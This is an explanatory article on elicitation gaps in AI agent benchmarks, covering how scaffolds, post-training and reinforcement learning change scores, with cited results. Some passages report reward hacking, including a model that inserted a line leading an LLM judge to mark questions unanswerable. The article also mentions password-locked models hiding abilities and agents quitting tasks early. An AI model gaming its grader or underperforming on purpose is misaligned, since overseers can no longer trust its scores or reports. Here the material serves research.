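# Elicitation gaps in AI agent benchmarks

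## What is an elicitation gap?

An AI agent is a language model connected to software that lets it take actions, such as running commands, clicking on a screen or sending messages, and see the results. Researchers compare agents on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a rule for scoring each one. A benchmark score depends on both the model and elicitation, which is the work people do to draw out the model's abilities. Elicitation includes prompting, tools, the software around the model, extra computation at run time and further training. An elicitation gap is the difference between the score a model got and the score it would reach with a specified larger amount of elicitation.

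METR (2024), a research organisation that tests what AI agents can do, used the term in its experiments on GPT-4. The concern has since reached the wider academic literature. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of how academic papers report AI capabilities, argues that if a claim about a model leaves out the elicitation setup, it is "really just a claim about a testing configuration".

### One run, step by step

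Before an agent starts moving a passenger to a later flight, a program assembles a text for the model with general instructions, the passenger's request and a description of each available tool. This program is the scaffold, or harness, the software that turns a model into an agent by running its actions, supplying its tools and managing what it sees. The text has to fit into the model's context window, which is the amount of text the model can take into account at once. Improvements at this stage can take very little work. METR's guidelines on elicitation mention agents that lack the current date or a correct account of how their own tools work, and adding one paragraph to every prompt would fix both problems. A booking agent with the wrong date will fail for reasons that have little to do with its skill at booking.

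The model reads the text, writes some reasoning and chooses an action, say a search for seats on Thursday. Its choice depends heavily on training. A language model first learns to predict text, and everything after that is post-training, including fine-tuning on worked examples and reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a program checks each attempt at a task and the training procedure reinforces the successful ones. Code suits this method well because tests either pass or fail, and coding has so far received most of the investment. Developers can also use more computation for each choice. One of METR's 2024 agents generated eight candidate actions at every step and took the one scored highest by a second model, which was trained on 8,947 human ratings.

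Next the scaffold executes the action and returns the result. The tools it provides affect how well the agent performs. METR's simplest agent had only a command line and Python, and a later version added file editing, web browsing and vision. The required format for actions can also cause problems for a model. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) describes a GPT-3 model that could not write its tool calls in the required syntax even after a reminder, and runs in which GPT-4o wrote a script into a file using a separate command for each line.

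The cycle may repeat dozens of times, and the record of past steps grows until it nearly fills the context window. The scaffold can then replace the record with a summary (compaction). It can also let the agent keep notes in a file, or hand part of the task to a subagent, a separate model run with a fresh context. All of these methods carry risk. A summary, for example, may omit a fact that the agent needs twenty steps later. The run ends when the model signals that it has finished or has used up its budget of tokens, the word fragments that models read and write. An agent with a small budget may run out halfway through a booking that it was handling correctly.

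Then a grader judges the end state. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide from the company that develops the Claude models, distinguishes the transcript of a run from its outcome. An agent may say in its last message that it completed a booking, but the outcome depends on whether the reservation exists in the database. Graders can make mistakes. Claude Opus 4.5 solved one flight-booking problem through a loophole in the airline's policy, and the grader failed it even though the solution was better for the customer. Fixing such a grader changes the test but not the agent, so any points recovered are not part of the elicitation gap.

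*From Question Answering to Task Completion* (Guo, Hao and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent as a model and a harness, and divides the harness into six functions: observation, context, control, action, state and verification. The flight-booking run uses all six. A weakness in any of them can lower a score that readers will attribute to the model.

### The definition

Write m for the model and e for a complete elicitation setup: the prompt, the tools, the scaffold, the token budget and any further training. S(m, e) is the expected score of model m under setup e, that is, the average over very many repetitions of the benchmark. Let e₀ be the setup that the evaluator actually used, and E the set of all setups that fit within some budget of effort. Then

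**gap = max S(m, e) over all e in E, minus S(m, e₀)**

If E includes e₀, the gap cannot be negative, and enlarging E can only widen it or leave it unchanged. Nobody can try every setup in E, so the best setup found so far gives a lower bound on the gap. The gap also depends on both the model and the benchmark, so one model may have almost no gap left in coding and a wide one elsewhere.

The formula doesn't define a specific gap until someone states E, mainly because E could include training. If E allows unlimited training, a model that knows nothing about bookkeeping has an enormous elicitation gap in bookkeeping, because a developer could teach it the subject from scratch. The gap would then include everything the model could ever learn and would no longer describe the model as it is now.

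Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, try to draw the line between eliciting and teaching mathematically. Their starting point is awkward for benchmarks: an ability that lies dormant in a model and an ability that is absent can produce exactly the same score before training. So they look at how the model learns. They train it on examples in sequence and record, before each update, how poorly it predicts the right answer. From each of these losses they subtract the average loss of the finished model on fresh examples, and they add up the differences:

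**EDL = Σ [ loss on example i before training on it − test loss of the final model ]**

The total, called the excess description length, measures in bits how much generalizable information the model learned from the training data. It stays small if the model already had the skill and needed only a few examples to start using it, but grows larger if the model has to learn the skill, because the errors that add to the total continue for longer.

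Experiments support the distinction, at least on short tasks. *Bits That Count*, a paper at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, found that elicitation needs orders of magnitude less information than teaching to reach comparable performance, sometimes only a single example. In *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models*, training only 10 to 100 randomly chosen parameters could recover up to half of the performance gap under study. Limited training therefore seems mostly to elicit what a model can already do, while more extensive training seems to combine elicitation with teaching. However, *Bits That Count* used tasks like arithmetic, reading comprehension and science questions, and how far its result applies to agents that must maintain a plan over hundreds of steps is an open question.

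### How an evaluator fixes the budget

Evaluators have to choose how much enhancement to allow, from none to anything that training could achieve. METR's guidelines aim at the capabilities "accessible with plausible amounts of post-training enhancement". What counts as plausible depends on who might enhance the model. If outsiders could steal the model, or the developer's staff could modify it, E should include fine-tuning. If outsiders can't modify the model but millions of people will use it, E should still include the prompts and tools that many inventive users would discover.

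METR also says that, at a minimum, the evaluator should fine-tune the model to follow instructions and use tools, and should provide a command line, room for step-by-step reasoning and some way of managing long tasks. A failure counts as spurious if a little training or a bug fix would remove it everywhere, and the evaluator corrects for it. A failure with no obvious fix, such as faulty reasoning about a tricky technical concept, counts as real if an honest attempt to fix it has not worked. METR called these categories informed guesses and had not yet tested them when it wrote the guidelines. The boundary of E is therefore a matter of judgment, and two careful evaluators could draw it differently.

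Other ways of specifying E have similar problems. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes one developer's policy, which ties the resources for elicitation to those available to people who might misuse the model. According to the assessment, the principle is clear, but the policy should give more detail on those resources, such as how much computation the developer assumes for fine-tuning.

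Working time is a more concrete measure. For *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, METR spent about two to three engineer-weeks each on OpenAI's o1 and the original Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and ran all the other models on the same scaffolding with minor changes at most. METR therefore described its results as a reasonable lower bound. Because the effort was uneven, differences in performance between those two models and the rest may also partly reflect differences in elicitation.

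E should also specify whether the scaffold may be tailored to one benchmark. *Improving Environment-Agnostic Agents* (Rodionov, 2026) separates general scaffolding, such as a file system and a command line, from scaffolding built for a particular environment. On ARC-AGI-3, a set of interactive puzzles whose rules the player must discover, the paper's general agent scored lower than a specialised one, even though the specialised scaffold supplied no extra rules or solutions. A gap measured against the specialised agent will be larger and less informative about how the model performs in an unfamiliar environment.

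### An invented example

In a made-up example, a model scores 80% on a coding benchmark and 30% on one in which it runs a small shop. The 50-point difference could come from harder tasks, a weaker scaffold, or a lack of training on anything like shopkeeping. To separate these causes, we could hypothetically give the shop agent a scaffold as carefully built as the coding one, and then as much relevant training as the model received in coding. Any remaining difference would be due to the tasks.

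| | Harder tasks | Weaker scaffold | Absent training | Gap if E allows scaffold work only | Gap if E also allows training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Case A | 35 points | 10 points | 5 points | 10 points | 15 points |
| Case B | 10 points | 30 points | 10 points | 30 points | 40 points |
| Case C | 10 points | 5 points | 35 points | 5 points | 40 points |

Every row has the same two published scores. In case A, the model would still score only 45% after all that work, so the low published score was a fair indication of its ability. In case B, a few weeks of engineering would raise the shop agent's score to 60%. Someone who can only change the software would find case C almost as discouraging as case A, but a developer who can train the model could raise the score to 70%.

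The shares attributed to scaffolding and training depend on which change is made first, because their effects partly overlap. A well-trained model may no longer need the reminders that a good scaffold provides. In case B, the scaffold adds 30 points when it comes first, but if training came first, it might add 25 points and leave only 15 for the scaffold. For a given E, the total is 40 points in either order.

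Tasks can also be hard in different ways. Shopkeeping is a messy task, meaning one with unclear goals, changing conditions, other parties or results that no program can easily check. METR rated its own software tasks for 16 such features. The average task had 3.2 and none had more than 8, whereas writing a good research paper would have between 9 and 15. Each additional feature went with a success rate roughly 8.1% lower than the task's length would predict. Agents therefore did worse on messier tasks, but the cause is unclear from this result, because developers may also have trained them less on such work.

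The 80% score is as open to question as the 30% score. If solutions to the coding tasks had leaked into the training data, part of the 50-point difference would come from an inflated coding score, and improving the shop agent would not remove that part.

### Noise and propensity

S(m, e) is an expected score, which an evaluator can only estimate from a sample. If the shop benchmark had 100 independent tasks, the agent tried each once, and its true score was 30%, the measured score would have a standard error of about 4.6 points. A rise to 38% after a week's work on the scaffold could easily be luck. METR saw almost the same rise in 2024, when improving the tools, prompts and choice of actions took a GPT-4 agent from 30±6% to 38±6%. It reported that the difference was not statistically significant.

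Taking the maximum in the formula adds to the error by favoring scaffolds that scored well by luck. An evaluator who tries twenty equally good scaffolds on those 100 tasks, each with independent noise, should expect the highest score to be 8 or 9 points above the true score. Choosing the best scaffold on one set of tasks and measuring it on another removes this bias.

Repeated attempts can also be mistaken for better elicitation. The measure pass@k gives the probability that at least one of k attempts at a task succeeds. An agent that succeeds 30% of the time on every task, independently, has a pass@5 of 83%, although it is no better at a single attempt. Real agents' success rates vary more from task to task. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that, on tasks that take a human expert between 90 minutes and three hours, a GPT-5 agent always succeeded on about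 a third and always failed on about another third. More attempts would not help with the tasks that it always fails. Extra attempts count as elicitation only if the agent can pick out the good one without help from the grader, as METR's agent with eight candidate actions tried to do.

Propensity is what a model tends to do by default, rather than what it can do. Some models stop early with most of their token budget unspent, or complete half a task and suggest that somebody else finish it. The default score is right for a customer who buys the agent as it comes, because it reflects the behaviour they will get, but it is too low as an estimate of ability. METR's guidelines treat giving up early and refusing on ethical grounds as spurious failures to be corrected. They also mention agents that pursue a hopeless approach for too long, and an instruction to keep trying could make a model that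 gives up early do this instead.

Rodionov's experiments show how hard it can be to tell a change in an agent's habits from a change in its resources. He changed one instruction so that the agent would stop and report when it ran into difficulty. A simple program then reminded it of the goal and let it continue, without giving it new facts about the task. Mean scores on ARC-AGI-3 rose by between 1.4 and 7.3 percentage points across four configurations. Scores also rose in seven of eight comparisons on a maze benchmark, while changes on a set of command-line tasks were small and mixed. The improved runs used more tokens, and Rodionov could not separate the effect of better use of information from that of additional computation. Under a budget E that fixes the number of tokens, some of the improvement might disappear.

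Deliberate underperformance is a different problem. *The Elicitation Game* (Hofstätter, Van Der Weij et al., 2025) studies it using models trained to hide an ability until someone enters a password.

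## Why has so much more work gone into coding than into other agent tasks?

In October 2025 Gabriel Alfour argued on the forum LessWrong that current models have large untapped abilities and that safety policies don't account for them. A commenter on his post reported far fewer agency errors when working with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, than occur in Vending-Bench and AI Village. Agency errors are failures to manage a task, such as losing the goal, looping or stopping early. In Vending-Bench a model runs a simulated vending-machine business, and AI Village gives several models their own computers and open-ended goals. The commenter attributed the difference largely to elicitation, because Claude Code had a better scaffold and more reinforcement learning behind it.

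The effort figures in this argument are guesses. One commenter who supported it guessed that Claude Code had received at least ten times as many hours of scaffolding work as Vending-Bench or AI Village. The commenter, who had no access to training records, also believed that Anthropic had done much less reinforcement learning for such tasks than for coding. Nobody estimated how much the missing work would have raised scores.

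Participants also disagreed about which kind of work mattered. Alfour credited the success of coding agents mainly to their scaffolds. Another participant replied that Claude Opus 4 solved 67% of the software repair tasks in SWE-bench with little more than a command line, and 74% with a fuller setup. If that comparison is typical, most of coding's advantage comes from training, and coding has received more work mainly because it is easier to train on than other domains.

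### What coding has that other tasks lack

Coding agents earn money, which pays for engineers to keep improving the scaffold. Paying users also reveal where an agent fails. Barber and Denain interviewed 18 people in the industry for a newsletter of the research group Epoch AI around January 2026. They note that companies such as Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, can turn user data into training tasks. Computer-use agents had much less funding and user feedback in 2025. The writer of the longer comment knew of only a demonstration from Anthropic and guessed that it brought in little revenue. Vending-Bench and AI Village were small research efforts without comparable income to pay for engineering.

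Code also often comes with tests that can grade an agent's work. A developer can take a software project as it stood just before someone fixed a bug, ask the model for a repair, and run the tests that the real fix made pass. Older tests show whether the repair broke anything else. Programs can grade some office tasks too, for example by comparing a pivot table with a reference table or checking whether the agent found the cheapest two-bedroom listing. But somebody has to write each check, and for many business tasks it is unclear what the check should be. No test will establish that a manager handled an angry supplier well. A second language model can score such work against a written rubric, though the agent may learn to score well without doing the work well. A simulated shop's final balance can also serve as a score, but it gives little indication of which of the agent's hundreds of decisions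 helped.

Even good tests need protection against reward hacking, in which a model earns the reward without doing the task. For example, a coding model might find a later version of the project that already contains the fix. Barber and Denain's interviewees consistently named resistance to reward hacking as the most important criterion for quality, and one founder said that achieving it took many rounds of checking. Builders have had the most practice preventing reward hacking in code, because code and mathematics were the first domains they worked on.

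Reinforcement learning also works best where a model already succeeds some of the time. Algorithms such as GRPO compare several attempts at one task and reinforce whatever the better attempts did. If every attempt fails, or every attempt succeeds, there is nothing to compare. For a task with success probability p and k independent attempts, the chance of getting at least one success and one failure is

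**1 − pᵏ − (1 − p)ᵏ**

If a model completes a task 2% of the time, 64 attempts will give a usable comparison between successes and failures about 73% of the time. At a success rate of 0.1%, that falls to about 6%. So several of Barber and Denain's interviewees wanted a success rate of at least 2% to 3%, or one success in 64 or 128 attempts. This makes a long business task that models always fail a poor starting point, and someone must first build easier tasks that lead up to it. Coding tasks already vary widely in difficulty. Developers can sometimes avoid the problem by fine-tuning on a single good run, which doesn't require a reliable grader or a mixture of successes and failures, but someone has to produce that run.

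Each of those attempts should start from the same state. For code, this means making a fresh copy of some files and installed software, which costs very little. Live websites change, and an agent cannot buy the same plane ticket 64 times and then undo the purchases. Some site owners also object. Amazon has sued the AI company Perplexity over its shopping agent and blocks most AI agents from its site. Developers therefore train agents on copies of websites and office programs. SemiAnalysis, an AI industry research firm, says the copying takes a lot of rote software engineering and is slow enough that laboratories have outsourced much of it. Barber and Denain collected some prices.

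| Item | Reported cost |
|---|---|
| Copy of a website | about $20,000 |
| High-quality copy of a complex product such as Slack | about $300,000, according to one interviewee |
| One training task | mostly $200 to $2,000 |
| One especially complex software engineering task | $20,000, in rare cases |
| Computation used in training on one task | about $2,400, as estimated by the start-up Mechanize |

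At these prices, cost is a weaker explanation than it first appears. A single copy can support hundreds of tasks. The $300,000 copy adds $1,000 to the cost of each task if it is used for 300 of them, which is less than the cost of the computation for training. Quality is a harder problem than cost. One laboratory researcher complained that people use AI to throw together buggy websites that are useless for training. A business simulation also needs customers and suppliers who respond plausibly, and a model could learn to exploit their quirks just as it exploits a faulty test.

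Code also has the advantage of a text interface. Source files, commands and error messages are all text, which language models learn to predict from the start of training. A computer-use agent may have to interpret a screenshot and choose where to click, using many tokens to do what one command could do. Much office work can avoid the screen, because many programs let an agent file an expense report or update a customer record by sending a structured text request. Training on those tasks is much more like training on code. An agent that runs a simulated shop through written orders and messages doesn't use a screen either, so the screen can't explain a low score there.

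Finally, developers build coding models and coding tools together. According to Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about language models, OpenAI has said that it trains its models to use apply_patch, the editing tool in its own coding agent. Claude Code's editing tool works by search and replace. *Better Models* (Ronacher, 2026) reports a possible side effect of such training. In Pi, a third-party coding scaffold, Claude Opus 4.8 and Sonnet 5 sometimes added invented fields when they called the editing tool. The edits were usually correct, but Pi rejected the calls and the model had to try again. Older Claude models did not have this problem. Ronacher suspects that Anthropic trained the newer models specifically on Claude Code's editing tools.

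If he is right, part of the benefit of coding practice depends on particular tools and does not fully carry over even to another coding scaffold. Tools that an evaluator invented for a simulated shop will be even less familiar to the models. The longer comment from 2025 contains a similar guess, that Anthropic had deliberately trained its models on Cursor's tools and that nobody had made a comparable effort for graphical browsers or simulated businesses.

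### Neglect or difficulty?

One person replied in the 2025 discussion that more errors don't necessarily mean less elicitation. If models are worse at computer use by default, AI Village will show more errors than Claude Code even when both have received the same amount of work. They still agreed that coding had received more effort, because Claude Code is a major product from a leading laboratory and its makers can borrow ideas from rival coding agents. The difference in effort alone doesn't show how much other agents would improve if they received as much work.

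The longer comment defended the original claim but accepted that computer use is harder in several ways, and it did not claim that equal resources would reduce errors there as much as in coding. It still predicted that increasing resources tenfold or more would close a large part of the gap, especially for agency errors. Both sides could therefore accept the same low score and history of investment, but they disagreed about how fast the score would rise with more elicitation. The two explanations can also reinforce each other, because a developer who gains fewer points per dollar from computer use has a reason to spend the next dollar on coding.

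Agency errors are a good way to test these views, since keeping a goal in mind is useful in any domain. An evaluator could give one model the same office task through a text interface and through screenshots. If the model lost track of its goal only with screenshots, the interface would be at least part of the cause. If it did so equally often with both, the cause would be something else, perhaps the length of the task or a lack of relevant training. The evaluator could also run a long coding task in a scaffold as plain as the ones used for simulated businesses. If the agency errors returned, that would suggest Claude Code's scaffold had been preventing them.

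Neither experiment shows how much training could add. To find out, a developer would have to train a model on office or business tasks at roughly the scale used for coding, then test it on unfamiliar tasks with new tools. Large, continuing gains would suggest that neglect explains most of the difference, while an early plateau despite good training environments would suggest that difficulty does. Without such a test, estimates have to rely on indirect methods, such as one commenter's proposal to bound the gap by comparison with tasks that models have been trained on.

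### Has the imbalance narrowed?

Laboratories disclose little that directly answers this question. Barber and Denain describe the market for training environments as largely hidden, and one reason laboratories build environments themselves is to keep their training priorities confidential. The best-known figure comes from a September 2025 report in The Information that Anthropic had discussed spending more than $1 billion on environments over the following year. The figure is not broken down into code, browsers and office software. By comparison, Barber and Denain cite a projection that OpenAI would spend about $19 billion on research computing in 2026, so laboratories could probably afford many more office environments if suppliers could build enough good ones.

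The interviews suggest a shift toward office work. Code and mathematics were still the most common domains around the start of 2026, but one interviewee thought that mathematics might be shrinking, while office workflows such as filing expense reports, making slides and updating customer records had become a major area of growth. One founder expected this work to "explode" during the year, though people who sell environments have an interest in predicting growth.

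Wing VC's *RL Environments for Agentic AI* goes further and names computer use alongside coding as the first markets for environments to reach a large scale. It says both domains are valuable and leave records that a program can grade. Wing VC is an investor, and its account fits poorly with the interviewees' recollection that code and mathematics came first. Still, the account weakens the argument that laboratories ignored computer use because nobody could grade it.

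Products had also begun to change the incentives before the LessWrong discussion. OpenAI announced an agent mode for ChatGPT in 2025, and Data & Society's *The Oversight Fallacy* (2026) describes such public agents as working largely by navigating websites in a browser. The comment about a mere demonstration was about Anthropic, so it understated the commercial interest in computer use across the industry. Laboratories have since partnered with companies that own business software. For example, Anthropic has partnered with Benchling in biology, and OpenAI with Shopify and Stripe in shopping. Barber and Denain think it likely that these companies often help build environments or tasks, but they do not know the terms.

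Meanwhile, builders of coding environments have moved from isolated bug fixes towards settings with issue trackers, code editors and the other tools that a working programmer uses. Spending on environments for office software could therefore grow quickly without catching up with spending on coding. By early 2026 the imbalance had probably narrowed for browser and office tasks with a result that a program can check. There is much weaker evidence that it had narrowed for running a business over a long period, where goals conflict and other people respond. Interviewees described longer tasks, multiple goals and extended exchanges with users as areas of growing interest, which suggests that training on them was still at an early stage. Barber and Denain expected the market to look quite different within a year, so a low browser score from 2025 is a poor guide to how much relevant training a model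 released in late 2026 has received.

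## How much does training change what an agent scores?

In March 2024, METR measured how much a developer's training affects an agent's score by running successive versions of GPT-4 in its simplest scaffold. The base model, trained only to predict text, succeeded on 5±2% of the tasks. The June 2023 release, which OpenAI had post-trained, succeeded on 30±6%. Switching METR's most elaborate agent from GPT-3.5 Turbo to GPT-4 produced a gain of about the same size. METR's own tools, prompts and reward model raised the June 2023 release's score further, to 38±6%, but as noted earlier, this increase was not statistically significant.

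The 195 tasks came from 12 families, which included solving programming puzzles, repairing faulty servers, copying a simple web game and answering hard science questions that the agent could research online. Question answering and reasoning made up about 60% of the weighted score, so long projects had little influence on the result. Each agent could use up to 500,000 tokens per task, and scores had levelled off by then, so a shortage of tokens does not explain the base model's low score.

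METR gave reasons why the effect of post-training might be smaller than it looked. It had picked tasks it expected to be informative for the agents of the day, and it kept some task families only after a GPT-4 Turbo agent had solved at least one of their tasks. A suite chosen this way exaggerates differences between agents in that range of ability. METR had also spent only a day or two on prompts for the base model, and better prompts might have raised the base model's 5% score.

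Other limitations suggest that the gains from elicitation could be larger. METR could fine-tune GPT-4 only through OpenAI's public service, which offered training on examples but no reinforcement learning and probably adjusted only a small part of the model. METR never fine-tuned the agent on human demonstrations. Dangerous abilities, which were METR's main concern, may also differ more from what OpenAI had trained for, which would leave more room for easy gains. Most of these reasons apply to METR's own 8-point gain. OpenAI had full access to the model and far more resources, so the experiment is a poor guide to how training compares with scaffolding given equal effort.

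### How the training works

Some companies publish their models' weights, the numbers that training adjusts, so outsiders can train these models further. *Training Long-Context, Multi-Turn Software Engineering Agents with Reinforcement Learning* (Golubev, Trofimova and colleagues, 2025) describes how a team mostly from Nebius, a cloud computing company, trained one such model, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct. Before this training, the model solved 11.4% of SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software repair tasks, in a scaffold modelled on the open-source SWE-agent. It struggled mainly because it didn't follow instructions and so wrote commands in the wrong format.

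The team started with 21,336 repair tasks from public software projects and removed about two thirds of them, including tasks whose tests gave different results when repeated. It ran the model ten times on each of the remaining 7,249 tasks and kept the 6,548 runs that passed the tests. Then it fine-tuned the model once on those runs, leaving out any turn that had caused a formatting error. The score rose to 20.5% without any examples from a stronger model.

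Reinforcement learning came next. The model made ten new attempts at a task, and each attempt received a reward of 1 if its repair passed the tests and 0 if not, minus a penalty for taking too many steps. The procedure then compared each attempt with the rest of its group:

**advantage = (reward − mean reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group**

If two of the ten attempts succeed, and none is too long, the mean is 0.2 and the standard deviation is 0.4. Each success gets an advantage of +2 and each failure gets −0.5. The procedure makes every token in the successful attempts more likely and every token in the failed attempts less likely, in proportion to each attempt's advantage. The updated model then makes the next round of attempts. The team repeated this cycle more than a hundred times.

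The score rose to 35.7% after the first stage of training and to 39.0% after a second stage with a longer context window and twice as many steps. The trained model solved more tasks in one attempt than the original model did with ten attempts at each (31.0%). Scores also rose from 14.5% to 35.0% and from 14.6% to 31.7% on two newer sets of tasks that the team had kept out of training. Leaked solutions are therefore unlikely to explain most of the gain.

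This method reinforces a mistake in the middle of a successful run as much as the step that fixed the bug. The choice of runs to learn from can also create agency errors. Other teams often discard runs that overflow the context window, but Golubev and colleagues found that many of these runs were stuck in loops. Discarding them removes the penalty for looping, so the model may loop more often as training goes on.

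### When every attempt fails

When all ten attempts fail, every advantage is zero, so the model learns nothing from the task. Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025) reported an extreme case in *RL Grokking Recipe*. They converted an old puzzle game about sorting robots into a programming language that no model could have seen. A small Qwen model with 4 billion parameters solved none of 100 test puzzles in 128 attempts at each, and ordinary reinforcement learning made no progress.

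The researchers then gave partial credit for each test that a program passed. The model began to learn, but its progress levelled off after about 100 steps, with almost no complete solutions. When they switched back to rewarding only complete solutions, its success rate stayed below 1% for around 450 more steps, then rose abruptly, and by the end the model solved every test puzzle. A developer who had stopped after 400 of those steps would have concluded that the model could not do the task.

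Changing the training algorithm may not help a model that never solves the task. *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?* (2025) tried several methods on a path-finding puzzle that the starting model never solved. All of them failed, although they worked on a smaller version of the puzzle. The model began to learn when easier examples were mixed into the training data. Developers of coding agents can easily give partial credit, because most programs come with several tests.

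### More before-and-after results

Golubev and colleagues also collected results that other teams had reported for coding agents on SWE-bench Verified.

| Agent | Starting model | Before | After | Learned from a stronger model? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Gym-32B | Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct | 7.0% | 20.6% | Yes |
| R2EGym-Agent-32B | Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct | 7.0% | 34.4% | Yes |
| Skywork-SWE-32B | Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct | 6.4% | 38.0% | Yes |
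| SWE-agent-LM-32B | Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct | 14.3% | 40.2% | Yes |
| DeepSWE-32B | Qwen3-32B | 23.0% | 42.2% | No |
| SkyRL-Agent-14B-v0 | Qwen3-14B | 18.0% | 21.6% | No |

Four of these teams began with the same model, but their starting scores ranged from 6.4% to 14.3%, so the size of a training gain depends partly on how well the untrained model was set up. The final scores varied even more. *SWE-Master* (2026), from Renmin University of China, later reached 61.4% with Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, which is 47 points above the highest of those four starting scores. An evaluator relying on SWE-Gym alone would have estimated the gain available from training at about 14 points.

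There are fewer results for office work. In *Scaling Enterprise Agent Performance with Reinforcement Learning via Verifiable Feedback Loops*, Chan, Kalmath and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen3 models on 506 expert-written examples to turn an insurance company's questions into database queries. Accuracy rose from 18.8% to 40.6%. Qwen3-Coder-480B, a much larger model without this training, scored 21.9%. The researchers work for Scale, which sells training data and custom agents to businesses and so profits if such training looks worthwhile. The data is confidential, so outsiders can't check the result.

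The scores are also uncertain, since Scale's summary of key findings gives 46.9% for the trained model instead of 40.6%. Scale does not state the size of the test set in its post, but all four percentages match whole numbers of correct answers out of 32 (6, 13, 7 and 15). If the test had only 32 questions, the large model beat the untrained small one by a single question. The task also involved one query and no tools, so it tested specialised knowledge more than the ability to act as an agent.

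Scale's other project, which was closer to agent work, had a model search long contracts with three retrieval tools and answer lawyers' questions about them. Training raised accuracy by 17 to 29 points across several Qwen3 models, and the best result was 83.6%, against 79.6% for the best untrained competitor. In the first version of this environment, however, a model learned to add a line to its answers that led the language model judging them to treat the question as unanswerable. Chan and colleagues then gave the judge stricter instructions. Between 100 and 300 training steps, the model's score rose from 71% to 90% under the old instructions but fell from 56% to 32% under the new ones.

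### Does reinforcement learning reveal ability or add it?

A trained model may have learned something new, or it may now do reliably what it could already do occasionally. Researchers try to tell these apart by comparing pass@k before and after training, with a large k. Suppose a base model solves each of ten problems on 10% of its attempts, and after training it solves seven of them 90% of the time and the other three never. Its average score on a single attempt rises from 10% to 63%. But with 256 attempts per problem, the base model would almost certainly solve all ten, while the trained model would solve only seven.

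In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) found that trained models scored higher in mathematics, programming and visual reasoning with few attempts per problem, but base models overtook them as the number of attempts grew. On one mathematics benchmark, a 32-billion-parameter base model was about 9 points ahead at 128 attempts. The researchers also read the base model's answers to the 25 hardest grade-school problems it had solved. For 24 of them, at least one answer contained sound reasoning, so lucky guesses did not explain the result.

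Yue and colleagues concluded that current reinforcement learning makes a model more likely to find solutions it could already reach, and often narrows the range of problems it can solve. Training on worked solutions from a stronger model raised the whole pass@k curve, which suggests that this kind of training adds ability. They left open whether their conclusion about reinforcement learning would hold for longer training, or for tasks in which a model acts and sees the results over many turns.

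Reinforcement learning can add ability, as studies using longer or better-staged training soon showed. Sun and colleagues cite ProRL, a study in which prolonged reinforcement learning extended a model's range on letter puzzles that the base model did poorly on. On their own robot-sorting puzzles, a model went from no successes to complete success after training. In *Does RLVR Extend Reasoning Boundaries?* (2025), a base model failed mazes above a certain complexity in up to 512 attempts, while the trained model solved about 10% of mazes with two turns. These results all come from artificial puzzles, and it is unclear how often the same thing happens in ordinary training.

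*The Debate on RLVR Reasoning Capability Boundary* (2025) treats narrowing and expansion as two stages of one process. It recommends training for a long time on only the worse attempts in each group, which largely preserved the variety of the base model's answers. Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, explain why pass@256 can fall even while a model is learning to solve new problems. If a problem yields one success in eight attempts, 256 attempts are almost certain to include another. More training on that problem can hardly raise its pass@256 but makes the model's answers less varied. In their experiment, the last 15 of 20 passes through the training problems raised the average single-attempt score on two hard benchmarks from 37.3% to 37.7% and cut pass@256 from 75.2% to 70.6%.

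When Chen and colleagues trained only on problems with no success in eight attempts, pass@256 rose above the base model's level on difficult benchmarks. Training could avoid the stall described above because they scored a wrong answer as −1 instead of 0, which lets an algorithm that does not subtract the group's average push the model away from its wrong answers. They also found that some problems the base model had failed 256 times became solvable during ordinary training, though even more became unsolvable. Chance could explain some of these changes, since a model that solves a problem once in 500 attempts on average has a 60% chance of failing 256 times in a row.

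A small number of worked solutions from a teacher can also extend the range of problems a model can solve. In *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Cai, Fang and colleagues, 2026), each of three training rounds began with worked solutions to about 20 problems near the limit of the model's ability. Average pass@256 rose 9.8 points above the base models, while ordinary reinforcement learning lowered it by half a point. The solutions came from outside the model, so this result resembles the distillation result more than it contradicts Yue's main finding.

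There is less evidence from agents. In *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*, Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter model to answer questions with a search tool. On 100 questions where the second search depended on the result of the first, the trained model did slightly worse than the base model with one attempt (33.5% against 36.3%). With 64 attempts per question, it solved 81 questions and the base model solved 77. Five questions were solved only by the trained model and one only by the base model. If each model were equally likely to be the only one to solve a question, a split at least that uneven would occur about 22% of the time. Zhai and colleagues attribute the improvement to a shift among strategies that the base model already used.

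On long tasks, it is harder to distinguish training that teaches a new ability from training that improves an existing one. Suppose an agent must get 100 steps right and succeeds at each step 90% of the time, independently. It will complete the whole task about three times in 100,000 attempts, so if it makes 256 attempts, all of them will almost always fail. If training raises its reliability at each step to 99%, it will complete the task 37% of the time. The task score makes this look like a new ability, although the agent could already perform every step. Real agents can correct some mistakes, which makes the effect smaller.

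### Testing agents before post-training

A fair test of the base model requires a way to run it as an agent, and METR's brief attempt with GPT-4 showed how hard that can be. *Evaluating Agentic Capabilities Before Post-Training* (Qin, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that requires no further training. The method presents the task as a log of thoughts, commands and results, which the base model continues as it would any other text. The log begins with three steps from another model's run, checked to ensure they do not reveal the solution. If the base model submits without editing anything or repeats a command, the program gives it one hint for each problem.

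| Model | Base model, one attempt | Base model, eight attempts | Post-trained model, one attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 34.2% | 56.2% | 49.4% |
| MiMo-V2.5 | 37.7% | 59.4% | 74.0% |

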